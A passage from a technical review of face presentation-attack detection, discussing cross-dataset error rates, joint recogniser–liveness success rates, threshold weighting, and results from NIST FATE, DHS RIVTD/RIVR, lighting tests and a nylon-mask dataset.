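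TAR-FAS does well on two mask datasets, CASIA-SURF 3DMask and HKBU, but less well on a third, HiFiMask, where its HTER is 17.97%. Zhang and colleagues describe the first two as containing kinds of attack missing from CelebA-Spoof. However, the ten attack labels that Lin and colleagues take from CelebA-Spoof include "3D mask", so masks are not new to the detector, though the materials may be.

The last column of the table is closer to what an operator would want to know. A threshold that stops 99% of attacks would turn away about a third of real users on average, and nearly nine in ten on CASIA-SURF, even though the average HTER of 12.68% seems tolerable for a difficult test. Even these figures are optimistic if the researchers set that threshold separately for each test dataset, because a single detector would then have seven different thresholds.

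Older generalisation methods did badly in the seven-dataset test. Lin and colleagues retrained SSDG and SA-FAS on CelebA-Spoof and measured average HTERs of 28.71% and 33.40%, compared with 20.86% for an ordinary vision transformer. But SSDG and SA-FAS learn from differences between training datasets, and here they had only one. The results show that they are unsuitable for training on a single dataset and don't contradict their scores on the MICO benchmark.

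Rebuilding another group's method also introduces errors. For FLIP trained on CelebA-Spoof, Lin and colleagues report an HTER of 13.60% on MSU-MFSD and 17.37% on REPLAY-ATTACK, while Zhang and colleagues report 19.37% and 25.67%. These gaps of six to eight points, for nominally the same detector, exceed many of the differences between competing methods.

A November 2026 study avoids choosing a threshold on test data because its detector gives its verdict in words. In *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing*, Yu and Yu (2026) trained a multimodal language model on 14,286 images from CelebA-Spoof. A second, larger model rewarded it for reasoning that matched what the image showed. The detector's ACER was 3.5% on CelebA-Spoof, 27.3% on the crowd-collected LCC-FASD and 40.9% on MSU-MFSD. Yu and Yu did not train on LCC-FASD or MSU-MFSD, but they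 used both to help choose the training settings, so those two figures are slightly optimistic. Over three training runs, ACER on MSU-MFSD averaged 41.3%.

TAR-FAS and InstructFLIP were also trained on CelebA-Spoof, but their HTERs on MSU-MFSD are below 6%. The threshold may account for some of this gap, but the training methods and the amounts of training data also differ, and ACER can be stricter than HTER. Yu and Yu could narrow down the causes by using the probabilities their model assigns to its two possible verdicts as scores and calculating the EER on MSU-MFSD. An EER far below 40.9% would mean that the model can separate most real faces from attacks but its threshold is badly set.

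## Testing recogniser and liveness detector together

An attack on a system that uses both a recogniser and a liveness detector has to get past both, so neither IAPMR nor APCER measures the system's risk. IAPMR includes attacks that the liveness detector would have stopped, and APCER includes attacks that pass as real faces but don't look enough like the enrolled person to match.

### The joint success rate

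The share of attacks that get past both components is

joint success rate = IAPMR × share of matched attacks that the detector passes

For example, if the recogniser accepts 80 of 100 attacks and the detector passes 12 of those 80, the joint success rate is 0.80 × 0.15 = 12%. The recogniser already rejects the other 20 attacks, so how the detector classifies them does not affect the system's security, although it does affect the detector's APCER.

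Most studies report only APCER. It can replace the second factor if the two components' decisions on attacks are statistically independent, so that a matched attack is no more likely to pass the detector than any other:

joint success rate = IAPMR × APCER

Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *t-EER*, derive this product for systems that accept a user only if both components do. They tested it on voice recognition, but the derivation applies equally to faces. They consider the independence assumption reasonable because a recogniser relies on a person's characteristics and a detector relies on traces of forgery. The assumption also lets different teams test the two components separately. In the ASVspoof competitions on detecting fake speech, for example, the organisers run the speaker recogniser and the participants supply only detectors.

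If fooling the recogniser and fooling the liveness detector aren't independent events, IAPMR and APCER give only bounds on the joint success rate. It can't exceed the smaller of the two rates or fall below IAPMR + APCER − 100%.

A photo held up to the camera has to get past both the recogniser and the liveness detector, so the stricter one sets the upper limit on its chances. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems*, state the common rule of thumb that a system is only as secure as its most vulnerable module. This is true if attackers can choose which module to defeat, for instance by feeding a file into the system behind the camera.

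### Why a good copy may fool both

Image quality could easily make attacks that fool the recogniser more likely to fool the liveness detector too. A sharp, well-lit copy preserves more of the target's features for the recogniser to match, and the detector may also be more likely to classify it as a real face. In the invented example below, the two components' decisions are independent within each row.

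| Attacks | Number | Recogniser accepts | Detector passes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 100 | 90 | 40 | 36 |
| Blurred | 100 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| All | 200 | 120 (60%) | 50 (25%) | 39 (19.5%) |

Multiplying the overall rates gives 15%, but 19.5% of the attacks succeed. Multiplying can also overestimate the success rate. A detector that relies on paper grain or screen patterns may find them more easily in sharp images. If it passed 10 sharp attacks and 40 blurred ones, only 10.5% of the attacks would succeed.

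Merging datasets can cause the same error. If the two rows are datasets recorded with different cameras, the product of the pooled rates is wrong even though the components' decisions are independent within each dataset. Multiplying the rates for each dataset and attack type and then averaging the products is safer, but running both components on the same attacks and counting the successful attacks is best.

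### A worked example

At an FMR of 0.1%, FaceNet accepted 99.8% of attacks and rejected 0.5% of genuine users in the merged tests of 2017. GRAD-GPAD's colour-texture detector had an APCER of 13.86% in the pooled test and 72.22% when trained without OULU-NPU. Both APCERs are for the attack type the detector missed most often, so the table also uses the shares of all attacks that the detector let through, 6.1% and 65.2%.

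The cost to genuine users follows from the same reasoning. A genuine user gets in only if neither component rejects them, so under independence

genuine users rejected = FNMR + BPCER − FNMR × BPCER

Subtracting the product avoids counting people twice if both components reject them. The detector's BPCER was 6.58% in the pooled test and 3.33% on OULU-NPU. All figures in the table are percentages.

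| System | Successful attacks, worst type | Successful attacks, all types | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet alone | – | 99.8 | 0.5 |
| With detector, pooled result | 13.8 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| With detector, OULU-NPU left out | 72.1 | 65.1 | 3.8 |

These figures are illustrative because they combine separate experiments. The 2017 tests did not include OULU-NPU, for example, and FaceNet's 99.8% is an average over photos and screens, not its rate for the detector's worst attack type. If both rates did apply to the same attacks, the joint success rate for the worst type in the pooled test would be between 13.7% and 13.9% however the errors were related, because FaceNet accepts almost every attack. Independence matters far more for the silicone masks in the invented table near the beginning, where assuming it gives 16%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 40%.

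With a recogniser as permissive as FaceNet, the joint success rate therefore depends almost entirely on the detector. The detector also causes most of the rejections of genuine users. The recogniser and detector may reject some of the same users, since a dark or blurred image could fail both checks. The system would then reject slightly fewer people than the formula predicts.

### Weighing attacks against ordinary impostors

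A system with one final score needs one threshold, and the best threshold depends on how often people attack the system. In *Biometrics Evaluation under Spoofing Attacks* (2014), Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel criticise two common practices. Some researchers choose one threshold for impostors and another for attacks, although the system can use only one at a time. Others, as in the 2017 tests, ignore attacks when choosing the threshold, which can leave the system needlessly vulnerable.

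Their alternative is the expected performance and spoofability (EPS) framework. It combines the two kinds of false acceptance using a weight ω between 0 and 1:

FARω = ω × IAPMR + (1 − ω) × FMR

IAPMR and FMR here describe the system under test, including its liveness detector if it has one. The weight ω can represent the expected share of attacks among all illegitimate attempts, or their relative cost. A second weight, β, sets the importance of false acceptances relative to rejections of genuine users. On the development set, researchers choose the threshold that minimises

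|β × FARω − (1 − β) × FNMR|

They then apply this threshold to the evaluation set and report the weighted error rate, β × FARω + (1 − β) × FNMR. With β = 0.5, this is an HTER that includes attacks. The EPS curve plots this error, or the IAPMR, against ω from 0 to 1 at a fixed β.

An invented example shows how ω changes the threshold. Scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 0.5. The average score is 0 for impostors and 5 for genuine users. For attacks, it is 4 with the recogniser alone and 1 after the system adds a liveness detector's score. FNMR and IAPMR are percentages.

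| ω | Recogniser alone: threshold | FNMR | IAPMR | With detector: threshold | FNMR | IAPMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 93 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 69 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 21 | 42 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 31 | 31 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

If one in ten illegitimate attempts is an attack, the unprotected recogniser rejects eleven times as many genuine users as before and still accepts 69% of attacks. The protected system's threshold hardly has to change.

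The rule balances the two kinds of error but doesn't necessarily minimise their weighted average. For the recogniser alone at ω = 0.1, it gives an average of 6.9%, while a threshold of about 2.7 would give 5.2%. An operator who knows how much each kind of error matters would do better to minimise the average directly. The framework also assumes that the attacks in the development set resemble the ones the system will face. The leave-one-dataset-out tests give good reason to doubt this.

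Chingovska and colleagues expect few attacks at supervised airport gates and more on portable devices, so they recommend comparing systems over a range of ω. Pooling impostors and attacks into one group would make the weight given to attacks depend on the dataset. If there is one attack for every genuine sample and researchers compare each genuine sample with all the other people, attacks make up 1/N of the group, where N is the number of people. That is 6.7% for the 15 people in REPLAY-ATTACK's development set, but 2.4% for the 41 in the merged set of 2017 if comparisons run across datasets. Merging the datasets would therefore give attacks less weight even though the risk had not changed.

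Kinnunen and colleagues use two thresholds, one for each component, so they don't have to choose a weight. They look for the pair at which the system rejects genuine users, accepts impostors and accepts attacks at the same rate. This rate, the concurrent tandem equal error rate, doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks in the data. But like an EER calculated on the test set, it doesn't predict how a system will perform in use.

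### Fused scores on REPLAY-ATTACK

Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel measured both components on the same attacks in *Anti-spoofing in action* (2013), a year before the EPS paper. Their recogniser, a statistical model from before neural networks, had an HTER of 0.14% and accepted 91.54% of the attacks in REPLAY-ATTACK. They combined it with three detectors in four ways. The AND rule requires both components to accept. The sum rule adds their scores. Logistic regression learns how much weight to give each score, and its polynomial version also uses their squares and product, which allows a curved boundary.

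In the table, HTER covers only genuine users and zero-effort impostors. All figures are percentages.

| Combination | Texture: HTER | Attacks accepted | Texture over time: HTER | Attacks accepted | Motion: HTER | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 11.04 | 8.93 | 6.46 | 4.00 | 4.74 | 11.78 |
| Sum | 13.74 | 6.77 | 7.79 | 3.62 | 10.31 | 9.10 |
| Logistic regression | 5.17 | 15.05 | 2.75 | 9.02 | 2.26 | 35.34 |
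| Polynomial logistic regression | 3.08 | 27.10 | 1.48 | 13.67 | 1.75 | 39.61 |

With the detector that follows texture over time, the AND rule accepted only 4.00% of attacks but rejected about 13% of genuine users. Its HTER was only 6.46% because HTER averages the rejection rate with the rate of accepted impostors, which was already close to zero for the recogniser alone. Polynomial logistic regression with the same detector rejected only 1.82% of genuine users but accepted 13.67% of attacks.

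Dividing 4.00% by 91.54% gives the detector's pass rate among matched attacks, 4.4%. Comparing this with the detector's APCER on the same recordings would show whether passing the detector is independent of matching, but the paper's results don't include that APCER.

The comparison gives the AND rule some advantage in stopping attacks. For that rule, the researchers set the detector's threshold at its own EER, which takes attacks into account, but they set the thresholds for the three combined scores using only genuine users and impostors. With a stricter threshold, logistic regression might have stopped more attacks without rejecting too many genuine users.

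The 2014 paper addressed this by varying ω. It tested four recognisers, each combined with all three detectors by polynomial logistic regression. Even at ω = 0, combining them with the detectors cut attack acceptance from 88.5–95.0% to 2.6–5.7%. The HTER that includes attacks reached about 25% for some unprotected recognisers at high ω, but never exceeded 4.1% for the combined systems.

The assumed share of attacks, ω, also changed the ranking of the four unprotected recognisers. One recogniser, which compares local image patterns at points on a grid, accepted the most attacks at ω = 0 (95.0%). At larger values of ω it accepted the fewest, because its threshold could rise with less harm to genuine users. Judged only by its IAPMR at the usual threshold, it would have looked like the worst choice for a system under frequent attack.

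Both papers used only REPLAY-ATTACK, so the detectors were trained on recordings made with the same camera and screens as the test recordings. The low joint rates are therefore weak evidence of performance on other datasets, where the same kinds of detector failed in the 2013 tests.

### One network for both tasks

Running two networks takes more memory and time than running one, which matters on a phone. For fingerprints, *ViT Unified* (2023) describes a single network that handles both recognition and attack detection and is smaller and faster than the pairs of systems it was compared with.

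An early attempt for faces, Kambič's *Multi-task learning for joint face recognition and presentation attack detection*, added a small detector to VGG-Face. The detector's HTER was 6.5–8.5% on REPLAY-ATTACK, which it was trained on, but 40.0–45.3% on OULU-NPU. Kambič tested recognition on only 40 pairs of images.

Kunwar and Rattani (2025), in *Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection*, show that face recognition and attack detection conflict. They trained a Swin Transformer, a general-purpose image network, to recognise faces. It correctly judged whether two images showed the same person for 99.43% of pairs from FaceForensics++, a deepfake dataset. After they retrained the whole network to detect attacks, its matching accuracy fell to 95.03%, and its recognition EER on Celeb-DF, another deepfake dataset, rose from 4.00% to 15.3%.

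They solved this by freezing the recognition network and attaching a small detector, trained on UniAttackData, to one of its intermediate layers. The detector's EER was 14.2% on prints and replays from the second version of SiW-M and 19.5% on MSU-MFSD. When they attached it to the last layer instead, the EERs were 38.47% and 51.17%. Traces of paper and screens therefore seem to survive in the network's intermediate layers. The researchers compared 18 positions on the test datasets, so the EERs for the best one are slightly too low. At the two neighbouring positions, the EER on SiW-M was about 20%.

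Kunwar and Rattani tested recognition only on real faces and detection on other images, so their results give neither an IAPMR nor a joint success rate. Assuming that the two decisions are independent is also riskier for a shared network, because both use some of the same features. The same concern applies to detectors that use the claimed person's enrolment data. Chingovska (2015) found in *Trustworthy Biometric Verification under Spoofing Attacks* that these detectors work better than general ones.

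### A joint test on merged data

None of these face studies measured a joint success rate on merged attack datasets. Chingovska and colleagues used one dataset. Kambič reported results for each test dataset separately, as did Kunwar and Rattani. Ibsen and colleagues tested both recognisers and detectors, but only on their single dataset of T-shirt attacks.

Much of the work for a merged test may already exist, because Nikisins and colleagues tested liveness detectors on the same three datasets as the 2017 recogniser tests. Where the two evaluation sets share videos, researchers could match the score files and count the attacks that got past both components. The best of the four detectors in that pool's documentation had an HTER of 11.9%. If its two error rates were about equal, roughly 12% of attacks would succeed against a system that combined it with FaceNet. Researchers could also use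 the matched scores to check, for each dataset, whether the attacks the detector misses are those that best imitate a person.

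## Checking pooled results against independent tests

Even a joint test of recogniser and liveness detector on a merged pool would cover only attacks that a few laboratories found practical to record and chose to publish. Estimating how often attacks succeed against a bank's app would require a random sample of the attacks on that app. Adding more public datasets narrows the confidence interval but does not make the pool a random sample of those attacks.

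### Why public attacks are a poor sample

Attackers choose their methods after a system goes into use, and they can change them. Suppose a liveness detector wrongly accepts 1% of photo attacks and 40% of attacks that use a certain kind of mask. If 5% of attackers use these masks and the rest use photos, about 3% of attacks succeed (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%). If more attackers learn about the masks and half of them use one, 20.5% succeed. Repeating the pooled test would not reveal this change, because the detector is the same as before.

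The materials used in attacks also change. The 2017 recogniser tests included attacks shown on a 2009 phone, and the older pools contain no nylon masks.

Developers have also had years to train on the public recordings. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026, *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*) point out that this makes the recordings less useful for testing commercial systems, because software does better on its own training data than on new data. Testers therefore need new recordings, or old ones they have kept secret. Howard and colleagues distinguish technology tests, which run software on stored images, from scenario tests, in which volunteers use the software under realistic conditions. Technology tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, but scenario tests also capture the effects of phones, lighting and users' behaviour.

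### NIST's test with undisclosed attacks

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports results for 82 algorithms from 45 developers, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested in early 2023 on about 20,000 attack samples and 21,000 bona fide ones. The attacks were of nine publicly described types, but NIST kept the images secret and did not announce which types it would use. Afterwards it named only the types that several developers' software detected well.

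NIST used five of the nine attack types to test protection against impersonation. For each algorithm, it chose the threshold at which the algorithm rejected 1% of bona fide images, then counted the attacks that passed. The threshold depends only on the bona fide images, so it is the same for every attack type. The table gives the percentage of attacks that passed for the best algorithm on each attack type and for three strong algorithms from ID R&D, Cyberlink and Kakao Brain. The "≥" sign marks algorithms outside the top ten, whose rate was at least that of the tenth.

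| Attack type | Images | Best algorithm | idrnd-001 | cyberlink-002 | kakao-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 1,119 | 7 | 10 | 18 | 7 |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 619 | 13 | 42 | 13 | ≥59 |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 4,573 | 1.2 | 42 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Silicone masks | 207 | 0 | 2 | 1 | ≥6 |
| Photos and screens | 1,417 | 0 | 0 | ≥0.8 | 0.1 |
| Photos and screens, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5 | 0.5 | ≥6 | 3.1 |

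ID R&D submitted the only two algorithms that made the top ten in every row. The stronger one, idrnd-001, stopped all the ordinary photos and screens but passed 42% of two undisclosed types. NIST set the threshold on the bona fide images of the same test, so the scores of these attacks must overlap with those of real faces, and a badly placed threshold can't explain the result. To pass only 1% of these attacks, idrnd-001 would have to reject 39.5% of real faces for Type 4 and 35.6% for Type 7.

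Pooling the five types by number of images, without the zoomed versions, gives about 29% for idrnd-001. Weighting the types equally gives 19%. A pool of only photos, screens and silicone masks would give 0.25%.

The zoomed images leave out the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it, which detectors can use as cues. Without them, error rates rose for all algorithms. For example, alice-001, from Alice Biometrics, missed none of the ordinary photos and screens but fell out of the top ten on the zoomed ones, which means it missed at least 6% of them.

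Ngan and colleagues also added together the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms. The combination beat the best single algorithm on every impersonation type, which suggests that the algorithms tend to miss different attacks.

NIST tested only passive software, which judges an existing image or video. It left out depth sensors, infrared cameras and active systems, which ask the user to do something such as blink. Developers could submit two algorithms and received a report card after each, so some may have used the first report card to improve their second algorithm. Even so, they got far less feedback than a public benchmark gives.

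NIST's schedule of face evaluations, created in 2016 and updated in April 2025, does not list attack detection among the tracks that accept repeat submissions. The 2023 results are for software that is now almost four years old, so they are better evidence of how much performance varies by attack type than of what current products can do.

### Tests of remote identity checks

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested newer products for remote identity checks, in which people prove who they are by photographing an identity document and their own face. Its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD) covered six active and 15 passive liveness detectors, with 660 volunteers and more than 1,200 attacks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. On printouts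 and screens, the median error rate was 2%, but one system's was 88%.

The median active system accepted real users 85% of the time, while the median passive system made no errors with them. Active systems had an error rate of 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for older people. Most public pools lack the demographic labels needed to measure such a difference.

Facephi, a vendor that took part, describes three classes of attack. Class A covers printed photos and images on screens, class B covers paper masks and videos on screens, and class C covers sophisticated attacks that require special equipment and a large investment.

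DHS followed this with the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) in 2025, and vendors began announcing their liveness results in March 2026. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of six active systems, but only one of 12 passive systems, stayed within the limit for accepted attacks. Eight passive systems stayed within the limit for rejecting real users, so most passive systems were convenient but not secure enough. The table shows three of the best results.

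| System | Kind | Real users rejected, % | Attacks passed, % | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | Below 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 4.8 | 3.3 | 23 seconds |
| Identy.io | Active | 6 | 0 | – |

Paravision and Idemia met all the limits. Identy.io stopped every attack but exceeded the 5% limit for rejected users. Times for active and passive systems are not directly comparable, because an active system's time covers the whole transaction, while a passive system's covers only the processing.

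Expensive attacks were not always the hardest to detect. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that the passive system from the biometrics company Aware stopped all class C attacks. Only one passive system met the limit for attacks let through, and it wasn't Aware's, so the attacks Aware's passive system missed must have been from the simpler classes. Aware's active system stopped all attacks in classes A and B.

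### The same users in different light

Howard and colleagues measured how often nine commercial passive systems reject real users when conditions change. In September 2024, they recruited 634 volunteers, who each took pictures with an iPhone 14, a Pixel 7 and a Galaxy S22. All used an app that took the picture automatically, and about half also took pictures with a staff member's help in office light and in very dim light. Before the test, the vendors set their thresholds, aiming to reject 1% of real users. The table gives the rejection rate for real users (BPCER) in per cent on the worst of the three phones.

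| System | Office light | Dim light | Automatic capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 44 | 31 | 24 |
| C | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 7 | 21 |
| E | 0 | 25 | 2 |
| F | 5 | 50 | 39 |
| G | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| H | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| I | 0 | 5 | 0 |

DHS uses 3% as its benchmark for this measure. Seven systems met it in office light, four with automatic capture, and only system G in dim light. Results also varied by phone. In dim light, system C rejected 66% of users on the iPhone but 4% on the Galaxy.

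The figures are deliberately cautious because they use the worst phone's results. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the results from all phones. It predicts that a typical system with a BPCER of 1.4% in office light would reach 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in dim light. The automatic pictures differed in the colour and direction of light and in cropping, so the test can't separate their effects.

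The published results cover only real users, so it is unclear whether the systems still separated real faces from attacks in dim light. If they did, a lower threshold for dim images would fix much of the problem, but otherwise it would let in more attacks.

### What a perfect score can rule out

Several of these systems passed no attacks at all. If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit for p at 95% confidence:

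p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The rule of 3 approximates this as 3/n.

| Test without a successful attack | Attempts | Upper limit for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory test with 150 attacks | 150 | 2.0% |
| NIST, silicone masks | 207 | 1.4% |
| RIVTD, if a system faced 1,200 attacks | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| NIST, photos and screens | 1,417 | 0.21% |

The RIVTD limit is probably too low, because each system may have faced only some of the attacks. If DHS had divided 1,200 attacks equally among the 21 systems, each would have faced about 57, and the limit would be 5.1%.

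*A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes a laboratory test under the ISO/IEC standard with 150 attack samples, 50 genuine samples and six people. A system that accepts 1% of attacks would still have a 22% chance of rejecting all 150. Accepting all 50 genuine samples supports only a BPCER below 5.8%.

Certification schemes, such as the one run by the FIDO Alliance, compare measured attack success rates with a pass limit, so the strength of a certificate depends on both the limit and the number of attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10%, a laboratory needs 29 attempts that all fail. It needs 59 for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. A scheme that allows some successes gives a weaker guarantee. For example, if it permits a rate of up to 5% in 150 attempts, or at most seven successes, a system with a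 true rate of 7% would pass about one time in six.

All these calculations assume that attempts are independent. If NIST's 207 silicone-mask images showed only ten different masks, and each mask counted as one trial, the upper limit would rise from 1.4% to 26%. NIST estimated the uncertainty of this result by resampling and reported "0 ± 0".

A low success rate per attempt can also add up. If a system accepts 2% of attacks and allows five independent tries, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of getting past it.

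### Nylon masks as a new attack type

The nylon-mask dataset that Manasa and colleagues published in November 2025 tests academic detectors on an attack type that the older pools lack. It has 3,760 bona fide images of 100 people and 51,218 attack images. (The abstract gives 51,281, but the four parts of the dataset add up to 51,218.) The attacks used 28 masks, with an average of more than 1,800 images per mask. Participants wore the masks over their faces or on the backs of their heads, and the researchers put them on mannequins in the same two positions.

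The researchers tested five existing detectors without retraining them. Two of these, FLIP and GAC-FAS, also appear in the MICO comparison above. Of the other three, DGUA is designed for unknown attacks, LMFD analyses image frequencies, and CF tries to isolate features that cause an image to be real or fake. Each detector had four versions, each trained on a different set of three datasets from OULU-NPU, MSU-MFSD, REPLAY-ATTACK and CelebA-Spoof. The table gives each detector's average EER across its four versions, in per cent.

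| Detector | Person, face | Person, back of head | Mannequin, face | Mannequin, back of head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF | 1.95 | 6.28 | 6.66 | 6.23 |
| DGUA | 3.39 | 4.43 | 4.15 | 3.39 |
| FLIP | 9.07 | 5.89 | 15.67 | 14.87 |
| LMFD | 12.57 | 9.19 | 12.51 | 11.12 |
| GAC-FAS | 17.41 | 28.40 | 20.00 | 20.18 |

Training on older attacks, mostly photos and screens, helped the better detectors recognise nylon masks. CF did best when a person wore the mask over the face, and DGUA did best in the other three cases. FLIP's error rate in these tests was two to five times its average HTER of 3.01% on MICO.

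Results differ widely between the four versions, so an average may describe none of them. GAC-FAS's EER for masks worn over a person's face has a standard deviation of 20.82 points. This would fit three versions with an EER of about 6% and one with about 50%, which is no better than guessing. For masks on mannequins' faces, at a threshold that let through 5% of these attacks, CF rejected 29.49% of real faces on average, with a standard deviation of 40.70 points. Three versions below 10% and one above 90% would produce these figures.

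Manasa and colleagues chose the EER thresholds on the nylon data itself, so a threshold fixed beforehand could produce much higher error rates. The camera may also have affected the scores, because real users recorded themselves with the phone's front camera, while the researchers used its rear camera to record masks on the back of the head.

### Where the tests agree and disagree

The tests differ in their attacks and thresholds as well as in their detectors.

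| Test | Attacks | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD-GPAD, colour detector | Ten pooled public datasets | EER on the merged development set | 6.1% of attacks passed, 6.6% of real faces rejected |
| MICO, TAR-FAS | Photos and replays from an unseen public dataset | Not stated | Average HTER of 1.3% |
| NIST, idrnd-001 | Secret images, three types undisclosed | 1% of the test's real faces rejected | 0–42% of attacks passed, depending on type |
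| Lighting test, nine products | None reported | Set beforehand by vendors, aiming for 1% | 0–66% of real faces rejected |
| Nylon masks, five detectors | A new kind of mask | EER on the nylon data | Average EER of 2–28% |

Public and independent tests agree most closely on ordinary photos and screens. The best academic detectors make few errors on MICO, several algorithms tested by NIST stopped all such attacks, and the median error rate in RIVTD was 2%. But one system had an error rate of 88%, so a particular product may do much worse than the best detectors.

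Their results differ when the attacks are less familiar. NIST's test used the same threshold for all attack types, so the undisclosed types are probably the reason for its high error rates. This fits the leave-one-dataset-out results, but nobody outside NIST can check whether Types 4 and 7 resemble anything in the public pools. Keeping the types secret stops developers from tuning their software to the test, but it makes the failures harder to explain.

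Comparing two tests of the same company's software is difficult for the same reason. Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation* reports that ID R&D's system accepted no attacks in RIVTD. The company may have improved its software since the NIST test, or RIVTD may not have included the two attack types that idrnd-001 often missed. A stricter threshold could also have contributed, since the system exceeded the 3% limit for rejected users on the iPhone, though it met the limit on both Android phones.

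Cameras and lighting are the more likely cause of disagreement in results for real users. In the lighting test, the vendors aimed for a BPCER of 1%, but several systems far exceeded it when the light or capture method changed. GRAD-GPAD's colour detector failed similarly, rejecting 44% of real faces in ROSE-YOUTU. A benchmark that chooses a new threshold for every test dataset would hide much of this error.

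Attacks inserted after the camera, which Xu and colleagues treat as a separate threat, fall outside all these measurements.

The government tests mostly covered commercial products, while the public benchmarks mostly covered academic detectors, so differences between the detectors may explain part of the gap. Running the same detectors on a public pool and on secret images would show whether they do. NIST's procedure already allows this, because developers send compiled software and the images stay at NIST. Entry was free in 2023, and the University of Coimbra submitted two algorithms. If NIST reopened the track, the creators of detectors such as FLIP and TAR-FAS could enter them with thresholds set on their public training data.
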